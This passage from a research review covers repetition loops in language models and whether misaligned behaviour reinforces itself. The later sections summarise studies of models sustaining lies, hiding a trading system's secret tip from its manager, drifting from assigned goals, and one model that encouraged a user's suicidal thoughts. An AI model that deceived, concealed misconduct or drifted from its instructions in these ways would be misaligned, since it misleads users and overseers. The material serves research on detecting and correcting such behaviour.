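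$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\log\big(1 - |p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\big)$$

where $p_n$ is the token's probability in copy *n*. The loss is lowest when $p_n$ equals $\lambda p_{n-1}$. With their setting of $\lambda$ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.6 in one copy should have 0.3 in the next and 0.15 in the one after. Half of the training used ordinary text, so that the model kept its ability to reuse names and phrases.

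The table compares the methods on continuations of Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, earlier tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
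| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Text by people | 1.1% | 0.01% | n/a | n/a |

Unlikelihood training with both versions removed the most repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening passage. People preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two.

When Xu and colleagues again pasted in repeated sentences, the probability still rose with each copy after unlikelihood training but fell quickly after DITTO. DITTO had an advantage in this test because it had trained on the same kind of text. Still, the comparison shows that training can make loops rarer without removing self-reinforcement, presumably by making the model less likely to start repeating.

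### Training where the loop begins

*FOCUS & RePAIR* separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If *R* is the probability of entering one, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying in it for another token, and $\ell$ the number of tokens that make a response count as looping, then

$$P(\text{loop}) \le R\,\rho^{\ell}$$

With invented values of *R* = 0.2 and $\ell$ = 60, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces this limit from about 11% to 1%, whereas halving *R* would only halve it. In theory, a small reduction in persistence can therefore lower the limit a lot. But in an established loop, $\rho$ can be so close to 1 that the second factor barely lowers the limit, so prevention is the better option.

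The researchers tested how easily a loop can be prevented at its start. They found where each looping response had begun to repeat itself, replaced the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping responses fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loops without the change, so replacing two tokens prevented more than half of them. No rule could do this during normal use, because a loop can't be recognized until more of it appears, but a training method can use finished responses, in which the start of each loop can be located.

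Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model on a single token at such a point. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to remove overused phrases. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. Each training example contains the text so far, one rejected token such as "Elara", and several acceptable alternatives.

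Let $z_r$ be the logit of the rejected token and $z_c$ that of an alternative. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\big(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\big)}{\sum_c w_c} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$$

The first term pushes each alternative above the rejected token by a margin *m*. Its weight $w_c$ shrinks to zero as the gap reaches the margin, so training doesn't widen the gap further. $L_{\text{target}}$ allows small changes to the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives but penalises larger ones. $L_{\text{other}}$ holds all the other logits close to their original values.

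Penalizing changes in logits rather than probabilities helps keep training from adjusting tokens unrelated to the problem. Probabilities must add up to one, so moving a lot of probability between a few tokens can change the probabilities of all the others, and a penalty on changes in probability would make training adjust those tokens too.

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer one continuation over another. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma 3 12B's stories, with almost no change in writing quality. DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

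Liquid AI adapted FTPO to loops in four steps.

1. The model answers hard prompts, mostly on maths and code, at a low temperature.
2. A detector finds the responses that loop, and the first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token.
3. Up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that point become the alternatives.
4. The developers rebalance the examples so that a few common tokens, such as "Wait" and "the", don't dominate. Suppressing those too strongly would harm reasoning.

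Liquid AI reports that the method reduced looping in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses to hard maths and coding prompts. The company also reports higher test scores, which it attributes to the reduction in loops.

### Comparing FTPO with a weight edit

Lazaridis and colleagues trained their own FTPO version of Qwen3.5-4B on 20,000 generated examples, of which about half passed a filter. They compared it with a weight edit that reversed the sign of 100 neurons. All versions answered the same 400 prompts, which neither method had used, with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

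| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | Loops, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Finished before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 95 |
| 100-neuron edit | 104 | 42 | 166 |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 |

FTPO was clearly better at removing loops, but a loop rate of zero overstates how many users would get an answer. Of the 181 responses that had originally looped, only 68 now finished, and the other 113 still hit the limit. Some of those 113 may have been sound answers that needed more space, and others may have kept correcting themselves in varied wording, as the edited Gemma models did.

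When the researchers let FTPO run through all its examples instead of stopping early, loops returned, and Liquid AI's detector flagged 26 responses. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 88% to 15%, whereas the version stopped early had scored 90%. The safeguards in the loss evidently don't prevent harm if training runs too long.

On Gemma 4 E4B, the three-neuron weight edit reduced looping from 18 of 96 responses to 2, but retraining left it at 18. The same procedure produced only 2,080 training examples, which may have been too few. The prompts could also matter, because the Qwen test used prompts from Liquid AI's own collection, whereas the E4B test used lists.

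### Repairing pruned models

Developers often prune a model to reduce the compute needed to run it, removing either some of its neurons and attention heads or whole layers. They then train it a little more to recover lost performance. *FOCUS & RePAIR* found that, under greedy decoding, a Llama model looped in 26.6% of its responses before pruning and about 63% after pruning by either method. Standard perplexity and accuracy tests can miss this increase.

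The paper proposes two changes to the recovery training. Normally, the pruned model learns to match the probabilities of the original. FOCUS gives each token an extra weight that depends on the original model's probability *q*:

$$w(q) = q^{\beta} + (1-q)^{\gamma}$$

If both exponents are 2, the weight is 1 when *q* is 0 or 1 but only 0.5 when *q* is 0.5. Training therefore gives priority to matching the original model where the original is nearly certain, which should leave the pruned model with less probability on unsuitable tokens that could start a loop.

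RePAIR resembles FTPO but trains on whole continuations instead of single tokens. It takes a response in which the pruned model looped, cuts it where the repetition began and has the original model continue from there. Training then makes this continuation more likely than the loop by a set margin.

The table shows results for a pruned Llama-3.1-8B with top-p sampling and 100-token continuations. A response counted as looping if one short sequence made up at least 30% of it.

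| Recovery training | Looping responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original model | 7.3% | 21.7 |
| Same, with unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.7 |
| Same, with DITTO | 5.3% | 22.1 |
| Same, with RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.1 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.3 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.1 |

Fewer loops didn't always make the text better overall. When a large model compared pairs of continuations, it chose FOCUS and standard recovery training equally often, 40.1% of the time each. FOCUS with RePAIR had a small advantage, winning 41.4% of comparisons and losing 36.0%.

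The researchers also pasted up to ten copies of a sentence into the context. With FOCUS, the probability of another copy rose more slowly, and adding RePAIR slowed the rise further. The self-reinforcement effect remained, so a model trained this way could still get stuck if a prompt contained enough repetition.

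## What loops explain about persistent misaligned behaviour

Misaligned behaviour may reinforce itself even when the model doesn't repeat any text. Once a model has told a lie, the lie is part of the context, and an answer that fits it may be more likely than one that contradicts it. The next lie can be worded completely differently, so a loop detector would miss the pattern. The same could apply to a model that has begun to cheat on a task or help with something harmful. But misbehaviour can also continue for reasons unrelated to the model's earlier output.

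### Three explanations and a test

One alternative explanation is a disposition in the weights, which can make a model misbehave even when nothing bad has happened earlier in the conversation. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 8 open models with 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

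A trained disposition isn't equally strong on every prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that answers were less misaligned the further the prompt was from the training examples, measured in the original model's activations. A model could therefore behave badly while a conversation stays near its training data and stop when the subject changes, which would look like somebody had broken a loop even if no loop existed.

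The situation can also give a model a new reason to misbehave at every turn. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave agents a business incentive to deceive customers but no instruction to do so. Lying rates varied a lot between models and between the eight service domains. Such an agent may lie ten times because it has ten opportunities, without any lie leading to the next.

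Researchers can use the same test for self-conditioning here, replacing the model's earlier output and checking whether the behaviour stops. Two further changes help distinguish the three explanations.

| What keeps the behaviour going | If researchers replace the earlier output | If they give that output to another model | If they remove the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback through the context | It mostly stops | It may spread to that model | It can continue |
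| A disposition in the weights | It continues | It doesn't spread | It can continue |
| The situation | It continues | That model may misbehave with or without it | It mostly stops |

Persistent misaligned behaviour can have more than one cause, so a real test would probably show a change in how often it occurs rather than show it stopping entirely.

The choice of replacement matters. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) replaced everything an agent had written in the first phase of a task, and its tools' responses, with random strings. The more random strings the context contained, the further the agents strayed from their goal. The strings contained no rival goal, so the agents seem to have copied the pattern of giving meaningless replies. A fair replacement would be ordinary good behaviour of about the same length.

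### How a chance answer becomes a commitment

Some lies may start by accident. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". No particular choice exists at that point, because the text in the context determines the model's state and is the same in every run. When Shkolnikov asked what the models had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options. When Shkolnikov then let sampling pick an option and put it in the history, the models favoured that option in about 99% of continuations.

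Sampling can also produce a false statement. In another test, the models read a log with seven warnings and were asked whether it contained more than five. Even when a model favoured the true answer, sampling sometimes picked the false one. Truncation usually removed the false answer, but it remained available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

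Together, these results suggest how a chance falsehood could become a sustained lie. But Shkolnikov tested the two steps separately, and the 99% figure comes from a harmless game in which any consistent player would stick to the same answer.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection, comes closer to showing the second step. A model played a character who maintained a false claim, for example about which donor's specimen a laboratory had used, for four to eight exchanges. The researchers then removed the instruction to lie but kept the conversation, and the user asked a direct yes-or-no question about the claim. The dataset includes thousands of final answers in which the model continued to lie. It therefore shows that a history of lying can be enough to keep a model lying, though not how often this happens.

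The situation affects a model's behaviour even when the history contains the same misconduct. In one of Shkolnikov's scenarios, a model plays a trading system that has used a secret tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did. With negatively worded questions, these differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

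### Harmful examples that affect unrelated answers

Afonin and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, so emergent misalignment doesn't require training. They explained this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

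Earlier prompts of this kind presented harmful answers as a series of questions and responses, then left the last response blank. This exposed the model to harmful text and also invited it to continue in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two effects. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports, followed by a question from a standard set of 64. The same answers appeared in one version as an assistant's earlier responses and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult.

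A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Across ten sets of examples, presenting the answers as earlier responses rather than as documents raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or similar subjects.

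One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the assistant-style examples, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

Further tests with the finance answers showed which part of the presentation mattered.

| How the prompt presented the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
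|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The instruction led to no misaligned replies when Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length.

The most relevant test for a model that has already given harmful replies used real multi-turn conversations, with harmful answers inserted as the model's earlier replies. Without an instruction to continue, only 0% to 4.8% of replies to new questions were misaligned, so the harmful answers alone hardly affected replies on other subjects. With the instruction, Gemini's misalignment rate rose by roughly 45 points, whether the harmful answers appeared as its own replies or as tool output. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers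 appeared as its own, but stayed below 2% when they appeared as tool output.

These experiments measured whether misbehaviour spreads to new subjects, but it may continue more readily on the same subject. When a search system returned a mix of safe and harmful documents, the instruction to continue raised the share of unsafe answers on the same subject from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. For finance, the share on the general questions reached only 4.5%.

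Many models showed no effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 behaved the same with both presentations. Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect, with examples of false beliefs. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight finance examples and weakened with more, as the model refused more often. By contrast, a repeated sentence usually becomes more likely with each copy until its probability levels off.

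### Agents that take over a drifting task

An agent can also drift away from its goal over a long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether a record of drift passes from one model to another. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift at each step *t* as

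$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the total budget. A fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

The messages made GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal, but all the newer models drifted very little over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini 30 steps into a run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

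Since these models behaved well without the bad start, something they inherited must have caused the drift. It may have been the text, but the new agent also took over a fund that held the wrong stocks. In a related test, agents put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held, so they failed to repair earlier damage rather than copying earlier behaviour. The simulation also rewarded drift with messages of praise. All the takeovers in the main test started from a single GPT-4o-mini run.

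Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with reasoning did too in most runs.

The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably there after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a fund.

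### No established link to copying circuits

No study appears to have linked the circuits that copy text, such as induction heads, to persistent misalignment. A link is plausible because induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which is also how examples in a prompt can produce emergent misalignment.

Simple copying can't explain what Liu, Wang and colleagues found. Induction heads copy text regardless of who wrote it, so they should respond to harmful documents much as they do to harmful replies. The misaligned answers were also about new subjects, so there were few phrases to copy. If induction heads contribute, other parts of the model must determine whether it treats the examples as behaviour to continue.

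The closest evidence comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Switching off selected attention heads made a model comply with fewer harmful requests and left its harmless behaviour mostly intact. The researchers didn't identify these as copying heads, and weakening them had little reliable effect. A direct test would be to switch off induction heads while a model reads its own earlier misconduct, then compare the result with the effect of switching off random heads.

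### Models that interrupt themselves

Earlier output can also help a model recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to describe body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability.

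Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, and the four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

McKenzie and colleagues tested what triggered the restarts by giving the openings of responses that had recovered to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded about 95% of the time. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses responses that returned to the topic gradually.

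Once the model returns to the topic, its on-topic text helps it stay there. While steering continued, a judge gave the model's output an average relevance score of 8.7. The score rose to 30.4 when the researchers put ordinary on-topic text before the output, and text after a natural correction scored 54.5. Feedback through the context can therefore sustain good behaviour too, though something else must explain the higher score after a natural correction.

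Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction was less useful. The model restarted more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues didn't steer the models towards harmful or dishonest behaviour, so it is unknown whether the models would interrupt such behaviour. Resistance to steering could also work against developers who use steering to make a model safer.

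### Changing the record

Repetition penalties act only on tokens, so they are no use against a model that deceives someone in a new sentence every time.

Changing how a model treats its context is more promising. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful block as untrusted evidence. The user's message was unchanged and still told the model to continue in the same style. In all four versions of the test, misaligned replies fell from between 40.0% and 56.2% to none in 105. The model behaved well even though the harmful text was still in its context. But the researchers had planted the examples and didn't try the system message on misconduct that a model had produced itself.

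Another drawback of deleting a model's misconduct from its context is that the model then has no record of what it needs to correct. If it lied to a user, the user remains deceived. Pakhomov and colleagues similarly found that, in planning tasks, a truthful note about an error worked better than a rewritten history.

A short addition can also redirect a response while the model is still reasoning. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, used a second model to monitor the reasoning and insert "Wait, think safely" when it became unsafe. Inserting the phrase within the first three steps was usually enough. On one set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, one model's rate of harmful answers fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. Accuracy on a visual maths test barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%, but the monitor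 has to run alongside the model.

### Limiting persona drift

Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can gradually take on another character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls this persona drift. The researchers had three open models play up to 275 characters and recorded the models' activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the characters' activations to the activations of the model's normal behaviour. A model's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character.

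In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model had drifted on one turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Drift didn't always lead to harm, though. A model playing an angel was about as far from its usual position as one playing a demon, but it gave fewer harmful answers.

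The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. This favours the situation over feedback as the explanation. However, the analysis can't rule out feedback, because the users were responding to the model's earlier replies and the analysis used no other predictors.

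Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the position along the axis. If *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* the axis and $\tau$ the minimum, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the axis has length 1 and the minimum is 10, an activation at 7 moves up by 3 and one at 12 doesn't change, so the rule does nothing while the model is in its normal range. It has to act at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

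Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The test prompts told the models to play harmful characters, and 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful before capping, so many were still harmful afterwards. Lu and colleagues chose the capping settings partly based on results from these same prompts. The evidence for gradual drift consists of case studies, including one in which an uncapped model eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, and it may interfere when a user legitimately wants the model to play a character.

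### Training a model to recover

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) explains that safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal but doesn't learn what to do once it has started a harmful answer.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to produce a special reset token when a response becomes unsafe, then answer again. The user sees only the text after the reset. The models first learned to follow an unsafe opening with the reset token and a safe answer. Training then used Direct Preference Optimization to reward resets that made a response safer and discourage those that didn't.

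After two stages of training to use a token that signals a new start to an answer, Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5% on 1,033 test prompts, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 10.6% to 6.1%. The first stage achieved little by itself because the models rarely used the token until after the second. The unsafe opening stays in the context while the model writes its new answer, yet that answer is almost always safe. So a model can learn to recover from its own bad output even when that output stays in the context.

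The trained Llama reset in 49.9% of its responses to the safety prompts, although only about 5% of the ordinary model's responses were unsafe, so many resets were probably unnecessary. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety similar. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to discard less text, by having the model name the type of violation and go back only a certain distance.

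Reasoning models need to recover from bad reasoning as well as bad answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly the start of the reasoning affects the answer. They gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

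| Model | Its own reasoning | Start from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Start from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

This is good evidence of feedback within a response, because only the earlier text changed, not the request or the weights. The last row also fits, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking was safer than either source of the borrowed reasoning and became less safe with reasoning from either one.

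Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two models to recover from bad starts. They began responses to harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and responses to harmless requests with reasoning that led towards a refusal, so the model had to change course to earn a reward. Compared with the same training without bad starts, this raised safety scores on openly harmful requests by an average of 12.3% and helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. The models did as well at maths and wrote about the same amount. Developers have to choose the number and length of the bad starts carefully, because these affect the balance between safety and unnecessary refusals.

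Bad starts borrowed from another model may not resemble a model's own failures. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore collect unsafe reasoning from the model they are training and use it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They report that the model becomes better at recognising and leaving unsafe reasoning. All these methods train recovery within a single response. They have not been tested on whether they help a model admit to a lie it has maintained for ten turns.
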